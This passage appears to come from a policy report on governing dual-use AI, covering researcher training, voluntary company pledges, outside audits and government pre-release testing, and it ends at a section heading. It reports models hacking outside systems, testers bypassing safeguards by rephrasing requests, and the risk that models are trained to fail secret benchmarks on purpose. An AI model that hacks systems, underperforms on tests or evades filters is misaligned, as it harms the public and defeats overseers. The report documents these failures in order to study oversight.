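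Universities give researchers few reasons to be careful. Many large universities have a board that can advise on misuse, ethics and export controls, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves. Professors told Boulanin and colleagues that scholars, especially junior ones, often don't, sometimes even when they are required to. Academic careers depend on publishing, and a young researcher who spends two months assessing a paper's dangers gets no credit for it and may see someone else publish first. A two-day workshop can't change these incentives, so Boulanin and colleagues want universities to consider responsible innovation when they decide on promotions.

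They name New York University, Delft University of Technology, Umeå University and Tallinn University of Technology as exceptions that have tried to bring ethics and responsible innovation into technical teaching. Three of the four worked with the programme on its events, but the programme shouldn't be credited with their teaching, because at least two of the three had an earlier connection. According to UNODA's *Promoting Responsible Innovation in Artificial Intelligence for Peace and Security*, Charles Ovink, who leads the project at UNODA, has also led responsible innovation work with New York University and Umeå, and professors from both sit on its advisory board. The organizers may have chosen partners that were already interested, or may know more about what their partners teach.

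### Did awareness rise?

Boulanin and colleagues write that there is "clear evidence" that the civilian AI community has become more aware of peace and security risks and more engaged with them. This claim is convincing for the largest companies. Ten years ago their work on responsible AI was mostly about discrimination and jobs, and now they have staff who study cyberattacks and biological weapons. The evidence is much weaker for students and small companies, because the researchers had no earlier measurement to compare with what they heard.

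UNODA's descriptions of the problem changed little while the programme was running. The 2022 plan described people in civilian AI as "too often unaware" of how others might misuse their work, and UNODA used the same words when it invited students to the Brussels workshop in November 2024. In July 2025 it wrote that many in the field still didn't realize that their innovations could have serious consequences for peace and security. UNODA was explaining why its work is needed, so these statements shouldn't be read as measurements of awareness. Awareness may have risen while many people remained uninformed, but the statements aren't evidence that it did.

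Even if awareness rose everywhere, other causes could explain it. OpenAI released ChatGPT 12 days after the Council adopted its decision. The plan's main example of misuse had been an older technique for making deepfakes. Within months, newspapers worldwide were discussing the dangers of AI. Boulanin and colleagues don't claim that their programme caused the shift. They attribute it to generative AI, the many elections of 2024, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and the change of government in the United States.

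A comparison group would separate the effect of training from the effect of the news. Suppose the share of students who could name a realistic misuse of their research rose from 20 per cent before a workshop to 50 per cent a year later. If the share among similar students who didn't attend rose from 20 to 40 per cent over the same year, the workshop added only 10 of those 30 points. The surveys that the planners promised would have needed such a group to show the programme's additional effect, because surveying only participants would give no way to separate those 10 points from the other 20.

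Greater awareness of dual-use technology doesn't always make people more cautious. OpenAI, Google and Meta used to be reluctant to take military contracts and no longer are. Boulanin and colleagues report that Ukraine's reliance on modified commercial technology made several European countries less worried about turning civilian products into weapons. Germany began to reconsider the "civil clauses" that keep some universities out of military research, and the European Commission proposed opening its next research programme to dual-use projects. A student who learns that a drone algorithm has military value may withhold it or sell it to a defence company. Some governments would welcome the sale, though it isn't what the programme was for. A survey that measures only awareness of military uses would count either choice as a success.

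Competitive pressure can also outweigh knowledge of the risks. Boulanin and colleagues cite reports that Google and Anthropic shipped products faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT, though both companies employed some of the people best informed about the dangers of AI. As in the two-company game, understanding the risk doesn't make it advantageous to wait. Training should therefore help most with mistakes that people make out of ignorance and can avoid with little sacrifice.

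### UNIDIR's roundtable and conference

UNIDIR relies more on discussion among specialists than on classes. In March 2024 it founded the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics with Microsoft. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, this is a multi-year initiative on AI in security and defence that brings together people from different regions and sectors. One researcher invited to join had studied how autonomous weapons carry out a commander's intent and what that means for the legality of an attack, a subject far from the everyday problems of a small software company.

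The database entry describes the roundtable as neutral, trusted and independent. Microsoft's involvement gives it a direct connection to a large developer, which a group of only diplomats and academics would lack. But Microsoft also sells technology to governments and has a stake in any rules that result from the discussions, so outsiders have reason to check who sets the agenda before accepting that description.

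UNIDIR takes the same subjects to wider audiences, including at a yearly conference on AI, security and ethics. For example, UNIDIR's Yasmin Afina moderated the public session covered in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation*, where the speakers included a judge of Egypt's Supreme Court and a representative of the registry for Nigerian internet addresses. Informing people like these is useful because they may later have to interpret or apply rules on AI, although they don't decide what goes into the next model.

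A forum is harder to judge than a training course because it has no set lesson for participants to learn. It may produce contacts that prove useful in a crisis years later, or a document that somebody puts into practice, such as UNIDIR's framework for companies that supply armed forces. Evaluators could test the framework's influence by looking for its wording in company procedures and government contracts, then asking the people who wrote them whether they would have included the same terms anyway. Attendance figures don't measure influence. UNODA counted more than 60 people at a New York side event in October 2024 and over 200 at a Geneva talk in July 2025, but the larger audience may have learned less than the 18 students in Tallinn.

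### What biology and export controls offer by comparison

Biologists have been arguing about dual-use research for much longer than computer scientists, and the programme tried to learn from them. In May 2024 UNODA and SIPRI held a public discussion on what the AI community could learn from the biotechnology industry about misuse. A biologist who wants to work with a dangerous pathogen generally needs a secure laboratory, physical samples and the approval of a safety committee. Training can teach the biologist when to consult that committee and what to tell it. By contrast, an AI researcher can often build and publish something dangerous with a computer and an internet connection, without anyone's permission.

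This also affects what an evaluator can measure. A biosafety committee keeps records, so an evaluator can check whether researchers refer more projects to it after training and whether those referrals change the experiments. Most AI research has no comparable records. The university boards that Boulanin and colleagues describe could create such records if researchers had to consult the boards about certain kinds of work.

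Export controls are a closer parallel for companies. A company breaks the law if it exports listed dual-use goods or technology without the necessary licence, so when officials train exporters, they are explaining a legal duty. Even a company that doesn't care about international security has a reason to listen, because ignorance could lead to a fine or prosecution. Ignoring advice from SIPRI and UNODA carried no comparable penalty.

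Outreach on export controls also aims to prompt actions that officials can count, such as licence applications, cancelled orders and reports of suspicious buyers. A rise in applications may reflect growing trade rather than the outreach, and a rise in reports may mean either that companies are more alert or that more smugglers are trying to buy. Even so, these counts record what companies did, which makes them more informative than asking participants whether they found a training day useful.

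The small AI companies' request for customer screening borrows directly from this field, and "knowing your customers" was among the planned podcast topics. Screening is easier for a company that ships machines than for one that sells access to a model online. An exporter has a delivery address and often has time to check it before shipping. An online customer may give only an email address, start using the product within minutes and return under another name after a ban. AI companies can ask for official identification, limit requests or monitor how people use the product, but each measure costs money or puts off honest customers.

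Awareness training is probably most useful where a duty or a source of help already exists and people don't know about it. The junior researchers who should consult a review board but don't are a good example. Telling them that the board exists, when they have to use it and how long a review takes would take little effort. Training can achieve much less where there is no board, no duty and no reward for caution.

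### How to test whether training changes behaviour

Training is easier to evaluate than a pledge because researchers can randomly assign students to a workshop. If more suitable people apply than there are places, the organizers could draw lots and give the others a place a year later. Until then, those waiting would form a comparison group just as motivated as the first. This would deal with a weakness in the evidence from the SIPRI–UNODA workshops, where students volunteered and the organizers then chose among them.

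Evaluations should measure what students do months later. Questionnaires are a poor guide because a workshop also teaches students which answers the organizers want. With the students' permission, researchers could look at the papers and code they publish over the following year and at the university's records of consultations with its ethics board. Assessors who don't know which students attended would judge whether each project could be misused and, if so, whether the student consulted the board, left out dangerous details or restricted access. They should also count harmless projects that students delayed or weakened for no good reason, since a workshop that makes people afraid to publish anything would otherwise look like a success.

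The study would need more students than the workshops have trained so far. Suppose that 10 per cent of untrained students with a risky project consult the board, and that training would raise this to 20 per cent. Researchers would need about 200 such students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With 100 in each group, about as many as the five workshops probably trained, they could reliably detect only a rise to about 25 per cent or more, and could easily miss a smaller but still worthwhile improvement.

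Students who attend will also tell others in their laboratory what they learned, so comparing the two groups will understate the effect. Researchers could avoid this by randomly assigning whole departments instead of individual students. However, students in the same department tend to behave alike, so each one adds less information. With 20 students per department and modest similarity between them (an intraclass correlation of 0.05), the number needed roughly doubles, to about 400 students from 20 departments in each group. That is a lot for in-person workshops with paid travel, but it is feasible if lecturers teach the handbook's exercises in their own courses.

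A trial with small companies could go further and test why they fail to screen their customers. Researchers would recruit companies for a study of how they handle orders and divide them at random into four groups. One group would get a checklist. Another would get a warning that suspicious test orders would arrive during the next year and that the researchers would publish each company's results. The third would get both, and the fourth would get neither until the study ended.

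The researchers would then send all the companies the same mixture of ordinary and suspicious orders, and cancel any accepted orders before delivery. They would use the ordinary orders to identify companies that look careful only because they turn away too many honest customers. An ethics board would have to approve the deception, and the companies that had received no warning would stay anonymous and be told about the test afterwards.

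In the compliance rule, the checklist lowers c, while the warning raises d and s. If the checklist works on its own, the companies mainly lacked know-how, and programmes like the one SIPRI and UNODA ran could help them cheaply. If it works only alongside the warning, the companies knew enough but had too little reason to act, and more training would mostly waste their time.

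## Signed pledges and how far companies have kept them

A company commits to more by signing a pledge than by attending a training course. AI companies have signed several pledges since 2023, and the same few developers have signed most of them.

| Pledge | Who joined | What it asks on dual-use risk |
|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test new models for help with weapons and hacking, share information about dangerous capabilities, protect models from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws |
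| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Governments published it, and companies can follow it without signing | Manage risks throughout a model's life, secure the model, report on it publicly |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, 20 by early 2025 | Publish a safety framework, decide which risks are intolerable, hold back a model that would exceed them |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Governments | No specific duty for companies |
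| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Monitor models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check the controls |

The 2023 commitments are the broadest. Companies promised to red-team major new models for help with weapons and hacking, but also to watermark AI-generated pictures, protect children and support work on climate change and cancer. The July version covered only models stronger than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company behind the leaders could release its most capable model yet without having to red-team it. According to Wang and colleagues, the White House extended the commitments in September 2023, when eight more companies signed, to any model stronger than the company's own previous best.

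The G7 code has 11 commitments on similar subjects. Companies haven't signed it as they signed the White House list, so it is hard to say who has broken it. Since 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about the code, in which they describe their own practices.

On paper, the Seoul commitments are the strictest. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to state at what point a severe risk from the company's models would become intolerable and how the company would keep the risk below that point. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't do so, a promise that no other pledge in the table includes.

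The India summit of February 2026 added little on misuse. Its declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", whereas the one from the first summit, in Britain in 2023, concentrated on safety, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The voluntary commitments companies made in New Delhi were about sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages.

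### The September 2026 accord

President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) signed the newest pledge on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul pledges, did not sign this one, and neither did any company from outside the United States.

The document has two names, which has caused some confusion. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. But webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* give its title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". All three accounts give the same date, six companies and four promises, so the "Joint Commitment" that commentators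 discussed in October is the accord itself, not a later agreement.

The companies promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies must also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
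3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord is more specific than the Seoul commitments about who does the checking, but much less specific about what would count as failing. It sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. If a company finds that its new model gives real help to someone making a nerve agent, it has to "remediate" the issue, but it decides for itself what the issue is and when it has done enough.

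The second layer addresses a problem that had just become public. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI employees saw the danger but couldn't get their managers to act on it. A team that reports to a board committee is better placed to get its warnings acted on, if the committee listens.

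### Turning promises into yes-or-no questions

It is too early to know whether companies will keep the accord. The best evidence on how AI companies treat such promises comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments on what the companies had made public by the end of 2024.

The White House text didn't specify what a company had to do to keep its word, so Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's safeguards. The three indicators for this commitment were whether the company keeps its weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limits access to employees who need it for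 their jobs. A company with public evidence for one of the three scored 33 per cent on the commitment.

Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, or about 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments' vague wording. For instance, it is hard to say what a company must do to "advance privacy".

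The companies' mean score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which signed only five months before the cut-off date, scored lowest with 13 per cent. Scores varied just as much between commitments.

| Commitment | Mean score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
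| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Model weight security | 17% | 11 |

The paper's score for weight security is 17 per cent in the abstract but 23 per cent in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in the text but full marks in a chart. The 17 per cent figure is probably correct because, according to the text, no company got full marks.

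Companies scored worst on the pledges that matter most for dual-use security. These pledges cover red-teaming, information sharing, model-weight security and flaw reporting by outsiders, and account for 12 of the 30 indicators. By the published scores, companies met about 36 per cent of those 12 indicators and 64 per cent of the other 18, with Palantir scored at zero for weight security. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented red-teaming for all the dangers on the White House list, and only those two had evidence of giving the government information that they didn't give the public.

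The high score for watermarking is misleading. Half the companies didn't make models that produce pictures or sound, and Wang and colleagues gave them full marks because they had nothing to watermark. Without those 32 automatic points, the overall mean would fall from 53 to about 50 per cent.

### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a company had broken its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company might guard its weights well without saying how, since a detailed description would help thieves. The 11 zeros for weight security are therefore not evidence that 11 companies left their weights unprotected, but they do mean the public could not tell. Wang and colleagues think companies could have disclosed more without much danger, because at least one company had public evidence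 for each of the three security indicators.

The points that companies did earn are also limited evidence that they kept their pledges. The researchers relied on the companies' own documents and excluded leaks and press reports, so a company would still earn the point for an excellent policy that its staff ignored. They also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material.

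The study also cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did. The researchers scored the companies that signed only once, and had no scores for them from before July 2023 or for similar companies that never signed. They counted evidence from as early as the beginning of 2023, so a document from that spring could earn a point for a promise that the company made in the summer. Companies would also have kept some promises anyway. All 16 reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

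The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Early commitment is a less likely explanation, because the first group had only about two months more to prepare. Existing differences between companies may also explain why members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74 per cent and the rest averaged 41. The forum's members are the biggest developers and have the most staff to write safety documents.

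### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul pledge to publish a safety framework is easy to check. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten of the 12 were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two, Nvidia and the coding company Magic, joined later. By that count, 8 of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, the most basic part of the pledge, many months after the deadline.

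The pledge probably changed what some companies published. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they promised something they had already done. The other nine published theirs later, with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon doing so in February 2025, the month of the deadline. This timing is better evidence that a pledge changed what companies did than anything in the study of the 2023 commitments, though it isn't proof, because customers and expected laws also gave companies reasons to publish. New frameworks will be weaker evidence of the pledge's effect, because California has required large developers to publish them since January 2026.

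Outside raters have given the frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries and scored them between 8 and 35 per cent. Most companies had neither set a numerical limit on acceptable risk nor specified which capabilities would make them pause development. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, no company scored higher than a C+.

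These marks depend heavily on the standard that the raters chose. Stelling and colleagues would have given only 52 per cent to a company that copied the best practice from every rival's framework. That may be a fair verdict on a young industry, but a score of 35 per cent is closer to the best current practice than it sounds. The raters also marked the text of the frameworks, so a company could raise its score by writing a better document without changing anything in its laboratories.

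Two of the companies with the best-known frameworks have since loosened them. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development.

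Both companies were responding to the problem in the two-company game, where a company that tests alone does worst. Anthropic's argument may be right, but if a promise to hold back lapses whenever a competitor doesn't hold back, it gives the least protection in a race, when the public needs it most. Anthropic's change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks it can't keep below its own limits. OpenAI's change is easier to defend because the Seoul signatories chose their own limits and expected to revise them, so a signatory can keep the pledge by loosening its limits.

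### Who audits the auditor?

Outside audit is the accord's most demanding promise, because someone other than the company looks for faults. How demanding it is in practice depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, who decides whether the auditor is qualified, and who sees the findings.

Under the accord, a company chooses the independent auditor or evaluator it promises to "partner with", and presumably pays for the assessment, as companies do for financial audits. That gives the auditor a reason not to upset the client. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but they can also lose their licences and have professional standards to follow. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with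 assessments of very different quality.

Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment, so she stands to gain from formal qualifications for assessors, but her examples are convincing. A company might agree on a narrow scope with its evaluator, get a favourable report and let customers take it as an endorsement of the whole system. It might also choose as its evaluator a firm that helped design the controls. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, explain their methods and submit to outside review of their own work. She adds that an AI audit needs both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to test a company's controls, and that neither expertise automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

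The findings go to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require companies to publish them or send them to the government. Some secrecy is reasonable because some findings would be dangerous to make public. But a company could safely publish its auditor's name, the questions asked in the audit and the number of serious problems left unresolved. Without at least that information, customers and rivals can't tell a rigorous audit from a lenient one.

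The accord's wording also lets each company set the standard for its own audit, because auditors assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended". If a developer designs a filter to block 80 per cent of dangerous questions about biology and the auditor confirms that it does, the control passes, even though an attacker could get an answer by rephrasing the question a few times. Certification in the chemical industry had the same weakness, since auditors checked companies' management systems and not their emissions.

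The White House has since added dates. After a meeting on 3 December 2026 between the six companies and the administration's AI task force, it announced that by 31 December each company would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will presumably use those standards.

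The dates are still an improvement, because they make some breaches easy to see. Anyone will be able to ask a company on 1 January who its auditor is. The promise about the board is weaker, because companies only "will aim to" have the independent committee meet by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that tries to meet that date and misses it hasn't broken the pledge.

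### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic, one of the signatories, had already let an outside organization, METR, examine its safety claims. When Anthropic loosened its framework in February 2026, it also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. In one of these reports, it concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, was low as of July 2026. METR published its assessment on 20 October 2026 as *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

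METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Developers are working to make their models more capable, so if weak capabilities are what keeps the risk low, it can be relied on to stay low only until the next few models. Good safeguards might have kept it low for longer.

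METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so the report offers little reassurance.

The review also shows that access to unpublished material can change an evaluator's conclusions. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review have to take METR's word for what those examples contained.

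Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic access to unflattering material. The critic then published an unflattering review. The accord doesn't oblige the other five companies to do the same, and it is unknown whether they will. METR could not make Anthropic change its monitoring or delay a model. It could only publish its view and leave customers, employees and governments to react.

The review has a more basic limit for dual-use security. It concerns the accidental risk of models misbehaving on their own, and doesn't establish how much Claude would help a criminal who wanted to break into a hospital's network or culture a pathogen. An auditor under the accord would also have to examine that, which would require specialists in hacking and biology.

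### For and against the accord

Londono (2026) welcomes the accord with reservations in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about frontier AI remain unanswered.

Congress is at an impasse over AI safety, so the alternative to the September 2026 accord was probably no federal agreement at all. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard quickly, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to do so, whereas a law that fixed today's testing methods might be out of date within a year. Because six competitors made the same promise on the same day, each has less reason to fear that an audit will put it at a disadvantage.

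Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US communications regulator who now writes for the Brookings Institution, disagrees in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, arguing that the accord lets AI companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This is the stronger argument because it applies to all four layers. The company designs the controls, appoints the team that checks them and hires the auditor, and its own directors receive the results. All four layers could work as described and still miss a danger that the company had decided not to look for.

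Wang and colleagues' advice for future pledges supports Wheeler on most points. They recommended that promises be precise, fit the companies that make them and let the public check the results. The accord does reasonably well on fit, since it covers companies that train and deploy frontier models and doesn't include goals such as curing cancer. It is less precise than it looks, for the reasons Desai gives, and it offers the public almost nothing to check. The White House repeated the main design fault of the 2023 pledge three years later, more than a year after researchers had described it.

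Some signatories don't regard the accord as enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it only "a start". OpenAI had gone further in June 2026 with its own blueprint for federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the blueprint would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. The accord itself states that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

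If companies believed that, the accord would have the backing that economists think voluntary agreements need. But Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, and the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, although the accord's most important promise is to let an outsider examine them.

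## Government testing of AI models before release

Under the September 2026 accord, AI companies choose who audits them. In pre-release testing, a government body examines the model itself, ideally before any customer can use it. The United States and Britain depend on companies' consent because neither has a national law that requires developers to submit their models for testing.

### How a test works

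A test starts when a company offers a model. The company doesn't have to hand over the model's weights, because testers can send their questions to a copy on its servers. But some questions, such as those about nuclear weapons design, are secret, and officials can't type them into a company's ordinary systems. The agreements CAISI announced in May 2026 therefore allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

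The company and the testers also have to agree on which safeguards to switch off. If a fully protected model refuses a dangerous request, testers can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Developers therefore often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Testing only the unprotected model would also be misleading, because the public never gets that version.

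If a model without safeguards gives useful answers to 80 per cent of dangerous requests, and its filters stop 95 per cent of those answers, a single request succeeds 4 per cent of the time. An attacker who tries 20 differently worded requests has about a 56 per cent chance of at least one success, if each try is independent. Testers who know both the 80 per cent and the 4 per cent can see how much the model's safety depends on the filters.

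In the United States, CAISI runs the unclassified tests, and specialists from other agencies may join in. They exchange information through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The testers report their findings to the company, which decides what to do about them. NIST calls the hoped-for result "voluntary product improvements".

Either side may publish something afterwards, but US practice has varied and the agreements themselves are not public. The table compares the main arrangements.

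| | CAISSI agreements | Executive Order 14409 | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Any that choose to take part | Anthropic and OpenAI, among others |
| Length of access | Not public | Up to 30 days | Not public |
| Safeguards during tests | Often reduced or removed | Not specified in the order | Some disabled in cyber tests |
| Main subjects | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Cyber only | Cyber, biological and other risks, including models acting without permission |
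| Publication | Stopped by August 2026 | Benchmark is classified | Regular public reports |

### The American and British agreements

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. That autumn, it and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published the results. The US testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using techniques that were already public. Anthropic had released the model about four weeks before the report appeared.

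Testing continued after the administration changed in 2025. CAISI renegotiated the two existing agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, and added those three companies on 5 May 2026. Meta was not among the five companies, though it later signed the White House accord.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is a large number for a small office, but it seems to include tests of models already on the market. Outsiders cannot tell how many tests came early enough to influence a release.

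UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also has no power to demand a model. It has still obtained several of the strongest ones, and it publishes much more than CAISI does. In spring 2026 it reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Companies have kept giving it access despite this publicity, so it can evidently publish test results while keeping other information about a model confidential.

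### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, four weeks after CAISSI announced its new agreements. It added a separate process for one danger, hacking, and gave the NSA the central role. Under section 3 of the White House text, the process works like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead work on a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can hack.
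2. The NSA director determines which models count as covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model that it is still developing meets the designation.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
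5. The developer and the government may then choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before public release as news reports have sometimes said. Trusted partners would normally get the model before the public does, so the public might wait much longer than a month. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company that gave the government three days would also comply.

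Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model could give dangerous help with biology without becoming a covered frontier model. CAISI's own agreements can cover such a model, but the 30-day provision wouldn't apply to it.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This should reassure developers that the NSA can't turn the benchmark into a licence by itself. But the clause doesn't take away powers that officials have under other laws.

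Within two weeks of signing the order, the administration used one of those powers to impose export controls on Anthropic's Fable, the public version of Mythos, because officials feared that foreign adversaries would use it against American companies and infrastructure. It later told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, as SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) recounts. In late July, Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) listed whether the new scheme was "truly voluntary after all" as an open question.

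The order provides for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, but it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer worried about leaks would need those protections in a separate contract.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August 2026 to finish the benchmark and the framework for taking part. On 3 August a White House official said they had finished, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The official did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Also on 3 August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

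Companies learned more about the tests than the public did. The White House invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and reportedly Meta to a meeting about them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had visited the week before to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly not part of these conversations. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the biggest companies.

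The complaint is reasonable because a small company can't prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't seen, and an investor can't estimate how long the review might delay a product. The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). No official list shows which companies have submitted models under the framework, and a company's attendance at a meeting in August isn't evidence that it later submitted one.

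The government has good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret. Developers who knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose or to do well only on them, and hackers could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. But the government could still publish how to apply, how long a review takes and how a company can contest a decision without revealing the questions.

### Flaws that testers found and companies fixed

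The most specific accounts of what government testing has changed come from the companies. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and software for its user. Under some conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI's engineers initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but CAISI's testers combined them with another weakness in an attack that worked about half the time.

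OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day after the testers reported them. This is good evidence that the testing improved security beyond what OpenAI would have achieved alone, because the company knew its product well and had still misjudged the danger. However, the testers found the flaws in the version that was already public, after using their early access to learn how the agent worked. In this case, pre-release access helped mainly by making a later test quicker.

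UK AISI examined the same product's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI changed its systems in response to some of them. The work began in May 2025, before either product came out, so OpenAI probably made at least some of these changes before release.

Anthropic gave both governments' testers several versions of its safeguards, along with unprotected models, and let them test repeatedly as it made changes. The testers found a general way around its filters, which led Anthropic to redesign part of the system instead of blocking a single attack. A safeguard that survives repeated attempts by skilled testers is probably stronger than one that only its designers have attacked.

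Companies choose which of these cases to publicize, and they have little reason to describe a serious flaw they didn't fix. The accounts show that testing can improve a product, but not how often it does, because nobody has published both the number of problems found and the number fixed.

### The nuclear filter

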